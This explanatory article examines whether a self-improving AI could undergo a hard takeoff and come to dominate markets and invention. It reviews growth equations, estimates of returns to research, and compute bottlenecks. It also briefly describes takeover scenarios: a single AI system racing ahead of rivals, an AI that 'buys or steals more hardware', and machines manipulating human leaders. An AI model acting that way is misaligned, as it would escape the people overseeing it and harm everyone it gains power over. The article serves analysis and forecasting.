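# Hard Takeoff: Whether Self-Improving AI Could Quickly Dominate Markets and Invention

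## What a hard takeoff is, and how it is supposed to lead to dominance

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical rise of artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman ability within days to months, too fast for governments and other institutions to respond. In a soft takeoff, the same rise takes years or decades. Arguments for a hard takeoff usually start from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does part or all of the work of building better AI, which then does that work better. Some people also expect one system to come out far ahead of all others and to use its lead to gain wealth through markets and control over technology through inventions and patents.

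Recursive self-improvement comes in degrees, and weak forms of it are everywhere. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. Google's own staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours on searches, so the company would save about 0.05% of its work time. Its next improvements would come faster by about the same proportion, which is too little for anyone to expect an explosion. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point at which a system's further improvement comes mostly from its own work rather than the work of outsiders. AI companies in 2026 are somewhere between the search engine and the crossover. Their systems already write most of the code, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), but people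 are still involved in most of the research.

### From Good's machine to the 2014 article

The argument goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

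Good also thought that the step from human-level to superhuman intelligence would be short. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, doubling the budget would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. An earlier estimate had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times that, a "megakeynes", but admitted that it might instead do harm on the same scale.

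Chan and colleagues now use "intelligence explosion" in a slightly more measurable sense, to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

"Singularity" is an older and vaguer term than "hard takeoff". In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann talked of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, though he seems to have meant ordinary progress getting ever faster. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tied the word to superhuman minds in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come through self-improving AI, but also through computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological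 improvements to the brain. He offered only analogies for what the world would look like a day or two, or a month or two, afterwards. He was surer that a ban could not prevent it, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban would merely hand them to someone else.

People have since often used "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion itself, as the philosopher David Chalmers noted in *The Singularity*. Others use the word even more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that "we are now in the singularity", but he also described a single long exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is close to the opposite of what Vinge meant. The takeoff terms are more useful because they at least commit the speaker to a length of time.

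The economic side of the idea reached a wide public in 2014, when Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in *The Independent* while the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. Citing Good and Vinge, they wrote that one can imagine superhuman machines "outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers", manipulating human leaders and developing weapons that people cannot understand. They did not explain how machines could do these things.

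### Compute, training and the two loops

The steps begin with AI developers' spending on compute, which means computing hardware (mostly specialised chips in large data centres) and time on it. Developers need compute for three kinds of work.

Developers make a model by training it. A model is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. The developer feeds it data and practice tasks, and a program repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers to improve the output. The largest training runs can take three months or more. Running a model means using the finished numbers to do a job, such as answering a question or writing a program. Each job takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, and the developer can run many copies of the model at once. The rest of the compute goes to experiments, which are mostly smaller trial runs to test new ideas.

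The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, but automation could make their research workforce much larger because AI systems can be run in many copies. Chan and colleagues consider systems that match expert AI researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems. They estimate that one leading developer's compute could then sustain a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers.

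Those millions of AI researchers would be driving the software loop if they improved algorithms, data and code while the chips stayed the same. If they find a way to run an equally capable model on half the compute, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers look for the next saving. The time each round takes, called the generation time, can be short because the developer can put an improved system to work almost at once. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with AI research fully automated, even today's rate of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

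In the hardware loop, AI improves chip designs or chip factories, or helps make more chips. Each round usually has to wait for manufacturing and construction, which take years, so people who expect a hard takeoff think it would come mainly from software. They think better chips would prolong or strengthen it.

### How fast counts as hard

Writers draw the line between hard and soft takeoffs differently. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did most to spread the idea of a hard takeoff, had weeks or hours in mind. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he expected a self-improving AI either to run out of improvements quickly or to shoot upwards, and thought it unlikely to settle on a pace that people would find comfortable. Bostrom called the transition from human-level AI to strong superintelligence fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades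 or centuries. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, reserves "soft" for self-improvement over years or decades, which could happen if, for example, the system had to wait for feedback from the real world.

A takeoff that lasts three months is moderate on Bostrom's scale and slow by the definition in *Takeoff*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, where "slow" covers months as well as years. For dominance, though, the length of a takeoff matters mainly because of what other people can do in that time. By that standard, a three-month takeoff is hard, because few legislatures could draft and pass a law before it ended.

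Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined takeoff speed by economic growth rather than by the time between two levels of AI. In the wording that *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes, a takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If output doubles in one year without such a four-year interval beforehand, the takeoff is fast. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be an upheaval, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than 23 years.

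### Speed, jumps and concentration

Much of the confusion arises because "hard takeoff" combines three questions: how fast capability rises, whether it rises smoothly or in jumps that nobody could have extrapolated from past progress, and whether it rises in one system or many. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a single AI leaps past the rest of the world in a very short time, and many readers still take "hard takeoff" to mean this combination of speed, discontinuity and a single system.

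A takeoff can be very fast without being concentrated in one project. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the matter with Yudkowsky in 2008 in what became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, has written that machine intelligence, in the form of computer emulations of human brains, could make the world economy double within months. But he expected the growth to spread across many projects, with no single one outpacing all the others.

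The reverse surprise is a smooth rise that still leaves one project on top. A wiki table, *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, lists this combination under the name of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. A little arithmetic shows how it could work. Imagine two developers on exactly the same smooth curve, one of them three months behind the other. While ability, on some agreed measure, doubles once a year, the leader is about 19% ahead. If the curve steepens until ability doubles every week, the same three-month delay puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 8,000. Neither developer has made a jump. The gap in time has stayed the same and the gap in ability has become enormous. (Whether the follower would really stay three months behind is a separate matter, since it might copy the leader, or steal from it.)

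A slow rise can also be jumpy, if an unexpected breakthrough occasionally interrupts years of modest progress. A fast rise gives rivals less time to catch up, which is a reason to expect speed and concentration together. That link needs an argument, because it doesn't follow from the definitions of the terms.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that self-improving AI would lead to dominance has four premises. In them, "system" can mean a million copies of one model, as long as they all work for the same owner or towards the same goal.

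1. AI research done by AI accelerates. For this, AI has to take over most of the research, including the choice of what to try and the judgement of whether it worked, and not just the coding. Each improvement must also speed up the search for the next one by more than the search gets harder as the easy ideas run out. And the process must not stall on anything that extra intelligence cannot hurry along, such as a shortage of chips for experiments or a training run that takes months no matter who planned it.

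2. The gains stay with one system. The leader has to improve faster than its rivals can copy its methods, hire its staff, steal its files or run the same loop for themselves. It must be able to make what it needs or buy it from people who are willing to keep selling. Its own government also has to leave it alone, or at least not stop the work or force the owner to share it.

3. The lead becomes wealth through markets. Market prices already reflect the guesses of a great many well-paid traders, so there must still be errors for a better forecaster to find, and they must be big enough to pay. The system has to trade in large amounts without too much price impact, which is the adverse movement in price that a trader's own orders cause. New errors must keep turning up after it has traded the old ones away. Brokers, exchanges and regulators must go on letting it trade.

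4. The lead becomes technological control through invention and patents. Invention has to depend mainly on thinking, and much less on laboratory tests, prototypes and clinical trials. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited period, and patent offices are supposed to grant one only for something new and non-obvious compared with the prior art, meaning everything already public. The system's inventions would have to pass that test in large numbers, under the name of someone whom the law accepts as their owner. Courts would have to enforce the patents, and competitors would have to fail to find some other way to the same result. An owner who preferred to keep the inventions as trade secrets, protected by hiding them, would need them to stay hidden.

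Some of these premises could be true while others are false. Research could accelerate sharply at five companies at once, and competition between them might then pass most of the benefit on to their customers. An AI well short of superhuman might make a fortune in trading without any takeoff, and an AI could produce many valuable patents without a trading fortune to fund the work. Trading profits could also speed up self-improvement, since a system held back by a shortage of chips could buy more if it traded well enough.

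## When self-improvement accelerates: the growth equations

The argument's first premise, that AI research done by AI speeds up as it goes, is a claim about growth rates. Most models of it come down to one short equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is some measure of how good AI is, such as how much useful work it does per unit of compute. The left-hand side is how fast A is rising, and k is a constant that sets the starting speed. The growth exponent, p, determines how much a better AI speeds up further improvement.

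Suppose A has just doubled. If p is 1, A now rises twice as fast in absolute terms, so the next doubling takes as long as the last. This is exponential growth, as with compound interest. If p is below 1, A rises less than twice as fast, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. If p is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last.

Each doubling takes exactly 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before it. The table shows the resulting times if the first doubling takes six months.

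| p | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 21 months | 10 years | no limit |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years | no limit |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 52 days | 35 months | 46 months |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 8 days | 19.8 months | 20.5 months |

The last column shows a strange result. When p is 1.5, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 20.5 months. The first takes six months, and all the others together take about 14.5. When p is 1.2, all the others take about 40 months. In both cases, A reaches infinity on a definite date, at least on paper. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, in a much narrower sense than Vinge's.

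Whether a hard takeoff happens depends on the starting speed as well as the exponent p, and for the first year or two the starting speed may matter more. A value of p above 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient. With p at 1.01 and the same first doubling time, A takes about 72 years to reach infinity. With p at 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, but if the first took a week, the first ten would take about 20 weeks and leave A about a thousand times higher.

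### Where the exponent comes from

The usual derivation starts with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for research in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that measures their productivity. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is below 1, doubling the staff less than doubles the rate of progress, because people duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the field advances.

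With a fixed number of researchers, this reduces to the first equation with p = 1 − β. Since β is positive, p is below 1 and progress keeps slowing. Jones explained the steady growth of real economies by population growth. Better technology had allowed the population to grow, and a larger population found more ideas.

AI could replace population growth in this story. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the step that recent models share. Suppose AI systems do all the research. The amount of research labour is then the compute available, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, A. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

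dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, because new data centres take years to build, everything in front of the last term is a constant, and p = 1 + λ − β. Doubling A then doubles the AI workforce, which speeds up progress by an amount that depends on λ, but it also uses up easy ideas, which slows progress by an amount that depends on β.

So p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Many papers express the same condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. The ratio has a fairly intuitive meaning, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, spells out: it is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If that number is more than one, each doubling of effort produces enough efficiency to supply the next doubling with some left over.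 (Most central estimates from past data are a little above 1, but the ranges around them go well below it.)

The notation is easy to misread because Ord uses r for the exponent called p here, while Chan and colleagues use r for λ/β. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses neither and states the condition as a sum. All of them put the threshold in the same place, but away from it Chan and colleagues' r differs from p, because p = 1 + β(r − 1). If λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, for example, r is 1.5 but p is only 1.25. With a first doubling of six months, A then reaches infinity after about 38 months, but someone who mistook the 1.5 for p would expect it after about 20. The difference is negligible at the central values Chan and colleagues use, where β is 1.01 and both r and p are about 1.39.

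### Growth that outruns every exponential and never reaches infinity

In the equation with p, anything faster than exponential growth reaches infinity on some date. Ord showed that this is a peculiarity of the formula. Let the speed of progress be any function of the current level, dA/dt = f(A). The time needed for a small rise dA is then dA/f(A), and adding up those times from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity gives the integral

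t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, its value is the time at which A reaches infinity; otherwise, A never reaches infinity. For f(A) = kA^p, the integral is finite whenever p is above 1, as in the table.

If f(A) = A log A, then f(A) grows faster than A, so A eventually outgrows any exponential. But the integral is infinite, so A is still finite on every date. A follows a double exponential, which means its logarithm grows exponentially. If A went from 10 to 100 in one period, it would reach 10,000 in the next, then 100 million, then 10 million billion.

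Ord suggests that research might follow this pattern because AI researchers learn a little from each other. If A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with log A, then dA/dt is proportional to A log A. He concedes that this pattern requires narrow conditions. Squaring the logarithm would make A reach infinity in finite time, while slightly harder ideas or slightly more duplicated work would produce a slower pattern of growth. He would have treated the whole class as a minor case if time delays had not made it much larger.

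Delays arise because A doesn't rise continuously. An improvement can help with the next one only after a person or an AI has tested it and put it to work, so every round has a generation time. In Ord's examples, this is seconds when AI redesigns the software scaffolding around a fixed model, months for a better training method, and decades for a successor to today's chip-printing machines.

If A starts at 1 and each round of improvement adds A² to it, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five rounds. If a round takes three months, that is a three-million-fold rise in 15 months, but A remains finite after any number of rounds. In the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after the length of a single round because every tiny gain contributes to the next one immediately.

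With a fixed generation time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. Rounds that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't meet it, because their sum has no limit, but rounds that halve each time do. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an example of halving rounds in 1985. If AI took over the work of doubling computer speeds, and each doubling also doubled the speed of the AI, the doublings would take two years, then one, then six months, and all of them would be over within four years.

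Once the rounds of self-improvement shrink fast enough, the size of the gain in each one barely matters. Even adding the same small amount every round leads to infinity in a finite time. Generation time, the length of each round, is therefore a better measure to watch than doubling time, which can fall towards zero just because the gain per round grows. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading labs to report their generation times.

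*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result with a different method. It keeps the continuous equation but assumes that an improvement enlarges the workforce only after a fixed deployment delay. A then never reaches infinity, however short the delay. With a three-month delay and r at 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. An AI that had doubled ten times by some late date would have doubled about twenty times after another 6.4 months, and about forty times 6.4 months after that. The proof covers only models in which every gain is delayed, and a second channel that worked instantly could change the result.

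If improvements arrive at random times in the model, the threshold stays at r = 1, but the single date becomes a spread of possible dates. As the event gets closer, the uncertainty stays just as large relative to the time remaining. At least in this model, then, forecasts of the last stretch would not become relatively more precise once it has begun.

Measurements over a limited period can't show whether AI growth will reach infinity by some date or only keep accelerating, unless we assume a shape for the rest of the curve. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many people would think it was heading for infinity. Ord points out that the same pattern, continued forever, gives growth that is faster than exponential but still finite on every date.

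### Why the infinity is not a forecast

A famous population forecast shows the danger of reading these curves literally. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but a month before that date the population was still finite.

Ord is not sure that anyone who works on intelligence explosions believes in the infinity either. It marks a date by which something missing from the model must have begun to limit growth. Chan and colleagues name two such limits, the need to solve some research problems in sequence and the maximum speed of physical hardware. AI could also reach a limit because its training data lack some kinds of information, because its basic design allows no more, or because any design can get only so much intelligence from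 a given amount of hardware and energy.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is especially likely to end the acceleration. He sketches a path in which AI first improves exponentially at the speed of human research. Automation then shortens each generation, and growth speeds up. When generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed, and later levels off near some ceiling.

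The equations are still useful. In the table's row for p = 1.5, a thousandfold improvement takes 19.8 months, and growth from there to infinity takes only the last three weeks. A model that broke down at a thousandfold would therefore have been right for almost all the time governments and competitors had to react. The level at which improvement stops matters far more than whether it stops at all, and the growth equations can't be used to estimate that level.

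### More researchers or better ones

In the derivation above, A had to measure efficiency, because only efficiency gains let a fixed stock of chips run more AI researchers. Halving the compute an AI needs doesn't make it more intelligent, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, and says that a model of rising intelligence is still missing. He sees the efficiency model as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would when that was more productive.

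Tadepalli argues by example that if research depends only on the total amount of labour, then enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Hardly anyone would believe that, however many students there were.

Tadepalli's alternative splits A into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute gets done on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well research tasks can substitute for one another, AI that could do half of them would multiply research output by at most about six, and AI that could do 90% would multiply it by at most about 370, however efficient the AI was. If only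 capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

This is a clear improvement on the single A, and it also shows that an explosion can happen without AI automating every task, provided the human share of the work shrinks quickly enough. On recent trends, Tadepalli puts capability comfortably above its threshold and efficiency very close to it. But the old problem now lies within each task, where an AI that does the work brilliantly still counts the same as one that does it adequately at a lower price.

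A measured p can also be below 1 on one reasonable scale and equal to 1 on another. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially on the underlying scale of playing strength. The choice of scale matters less for whether a measure reaches infinity, because a quantity and its logarithm grow without limit together.

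Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, the average time a system works before making a mistake is infinite for any system that never makes one. Ord thinks the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is somewhat similar. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long they take skilled humans. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, which is far short of superhuman ability at everything.

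### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Before most of these models appeared, Yudkowsky (2013) described a less formal version of the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". If a mind uses its thinking to become bigger, faster or better designed, does it gain enough extra thinking to keep improving?

He introduced the idea with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Physicists use k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to (unrelated to the constant in the growth equation). If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the neutrons released immediately, called prompt neutrons, had been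 enough to bring k to 1.0006 on their own, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky meant the chain reaction as an illustration, not as evidence about AI. It shows that the same k can produce a manageable reaction or a disaster, depending on the generation time. It also shows that an explosion doesn't need p above 1, since a chain reaction with a constant k grows exponentially (p = 1) and can still destroy a city.

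He then described three possible worlds. In an "intelligence fizzle", problems get harder so fast that a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one would, and hardly anyone bothers to build them. In an "intelligence combustion", which he attributed roughly to Robin Hanson, AI joins a world economy that is already reinvesting its gains, and growth gradually speeds up. In an "intelligence explosion", the first AI with good enough returns rewrites its software, buys or steals more hardware, and gets far ahead before anyone has to build a chip factory.

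Yudkowsky's main argument for the explosion came from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step to *Homo erectus* from its ape-like ancestors, so better brains apparently did not become drastically harder to find. He also argued that people have never been able to reinvest the gains from their discoveries in larger brains or faster neurons, as an AI could. The second point is stronger, because the first rests on a couple of data points from a process that worked nothing like engineering, and Yudkowsky called his short version of it "incredibly oversimplified". He wanted people on every side to write down the return curves they believed in. So far, the models with λ and β do this for the number of researchers, but hardly at all for their quality.

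### One AI among 30,000 researchers

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall thought simple arithmetic ruled out a lone AI improving itself overnight. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, from 2009, he estimated that about 30,000 people in the United States worked in fields relevant to building minds. One AI as good as one of them would add a thirty-thousandth to the effort. Its rate of self-improvement would be "essentially flat", like that of a single human researcher trying to do the whole field's work.

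Hall concluded that such an AI would do better to hire itself out as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year. It could not expect to catch up later, because its suppliers would be improving too. He thought the conclusion would hold even if the AI spent all its resources on self-improvement and the field had only 300 people.

The reply is that developers would run many AI researchers at once. Chan and colleagues estimated that each developer could run millions by counting tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200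 million. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, used a similar method but counted only work that AI could already do, and estimated about 7 million.

Even 2 million copies would be more than 60 times the size of the entire field Hall described. The estimate assumes expert-level AI at today's running costs and a company that stops serving customers to put all its capacity into research. Still, a small error by Hall would be enough for his argument to fail, because a developer needs only 30,000 copies to match that field.

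Hall had considered that case, in which the 30,000 researchers resign in favour of 30,000 copies and use their old salaries to rent servers. Hardware and software both keep improving at their usual rates, so the workforce more than triples every year and reaches the equivalent of about 5 billion people after a decade. Hall called this an upper bound. But he kept the rate of software progress the same while the workforce grew more than 150,000-fold. This amounts to assuming that ideas get harder to find just fast enough to cancel all the extra effort, when r is supposed to measure whether they do.

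His point about trade is stronger. No AI company makes all its own chips, and a large number of AI copies would still depend on outside suppliers for them.

The copies also have to be able to work at the same time. In Jones's equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, even if there are already a billion of them. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argues that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to try a change and see the result before they knew what to try next. Identical copies also tend to think alike, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

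A project can use only so many researchers at any moment, though better tools for dividing and coordinating the work can raise that limit. If those tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the equations in this section hold. If they lag somewhat behind, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If they lag far enough, automation raises the growth rate once, and growth then stops accelerating. AI researchers may start with an advantage, since they can share code and results without years of training. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

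## What could slow AI research done by AI

Trammell worries about crowding, but other things could also keep the loop from accelerating. Chan and colleagues name four kinds of friction: diminishing returns to research, limits on compute and data, tasks that AI cannot do, and work that takes a long time no matter who does it. They think AI could overcome all four, but they call their evidence preliminary and partly indirect.

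### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may reach roughly human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that others expect to follow. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. The chip industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, from 1971 to 2014, but its research productivity fell eighteen-fold and it had to spend vastly more on labour and equipment. AI researchers would also face the harder problems that remain.

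The growth equations already include the fact that ideas get harder to find, which is what a positive β means. The dispute is about r, and the chip example is evidence against Thorstad's position. Transistor counts that double every two years double about 21 times in 43 years. If research productivity fell eighteen-fold while progress kept the same pace, research effort must have grown about eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistor counts, an r of about 5. Some of that effort was equipment, so the figure for researchers alone would be lower, but r could fall a long way from 5 before it reached 1. People were doing most of the research, so better chips didn't set off an explosion.

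Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in Go ratings, weather forecasting and protein folding. This is a good reason not to treat a gain in efficiency as an equal gain in intelligence. Transistor counts rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. The argument is weaker against a pure efficiency explosion, which needs more AI researchers but not more intelligent ones.

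Thorstad's better argument is about how long the acceleration could last. The view he criticizes requires it to continue until machines exceed people by about as much as people exceed mice. Chalmers supported this view by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He thought a fairly small advantage in design ability had let Turing design a computer, when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the field's earliest years, when the easy ideas had not yet been found. He thinks Bostrom similarly offers plausible ways for AI to improve quickly for a while, but no good reason to expect the improvement to continue.

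Any estimate of r from past data has the same weakness. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1, and nobody knows how much progress would happen before then. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a period of self-amplifying progress that ends when rising difficulty overtakes the feedback, unless a major new approach creates room for further progress. This limits the size of an intelligence explosion but gives little reason to think one couldn't start.

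### Estimating the returns to research

To estimate r, researchers need to know how many times AI software doubled in efficiency over some period, and how many times the research effort behind it doubled. Neither is easy to observe. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the number of published papers as a stand-in for effort in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error). For efficiency, they used earlier estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given result had fallen.

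The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability if the model is right, are much wider. The interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is the only one entirely above 1. The others run from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

Counts of language papers also miss work from other fields, such as the computer vision research that inspired a technique in the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, measuring research effort by OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models rose about threefold. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, these figures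 give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. But this method leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise r. Tadepalli lists other published estimates, which range from about 0.8, for chess programs, to 4.

Chan and colleagues explain that compute grew fast throughout the period these estimates cover, and that some software advances, including the Transformer, help mainly at large scale. Some of the apparent progress in software may therefore be due to the extra chips, in which case r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. But most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which tends to understate progress in software.

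Chan and colleagues calculate how fast software would improve if the central estimates were right and nothing else slowed progress. They average the estimates for the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

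The calculation is cautious in one way, because it assumes that progress would start at today's pace even after millions of AI researchers replaced thousands of people. But its λ of 1.40 is odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by 2.6, whereas crowding would make the rate less than double. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The uncertainty in r matters far more. If r were 0.73, the bottom of the range for computer vision, and β were still 1.01, the same nine doublings would take about eight years, and each would take longer than the last.

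### Compute for experiments

AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. In the software loop, the number of researchers grows while the number of chips stays the same.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research output is 2KL/(K + L), where K is compute and L is labour. With one unit of each, output is 1. If compute stays at one unit, ten units of labour raise output to 1.82, and a hundred raise it to 1.98. More labour alone can never quite double output.

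The elasticity in this example is 0.5. The table shows what happens at other elasticities when compute stays fixed and the two inputs start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu work out how self-improvement depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If the elasticity is above 1, compute doesn't change the threshold, which stays at r = 1. If it is exactly 1, extra labour counts only in proportion to labour's share of the work. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, which divides all their estimates of r by three and leaves them all below 1. If the elasticity is below 1,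 lasting acceleration requires ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other, from what AI companies bought. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so if it can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. They put together 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, pay, compute and the rental price of chips. For every 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. This elasticity, 2.58, is high enough that limited compute would not prevent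 an intelligence explosion.

The answer reverses if a useful experiment has to be nearly as big as the largest training runs of its time. Those runs have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to a researcher's pay, even though each calculation has become cheaper. Yet companies have spent a growing share of their money on compute. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as its price rises usually have no good replacement for it. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for the size of training runs, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers, however many, add nothing without extra experiments.

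Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio in a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second version, as they admit, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The first version has better data, but if it were the right model, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and doing so changed the result completely.

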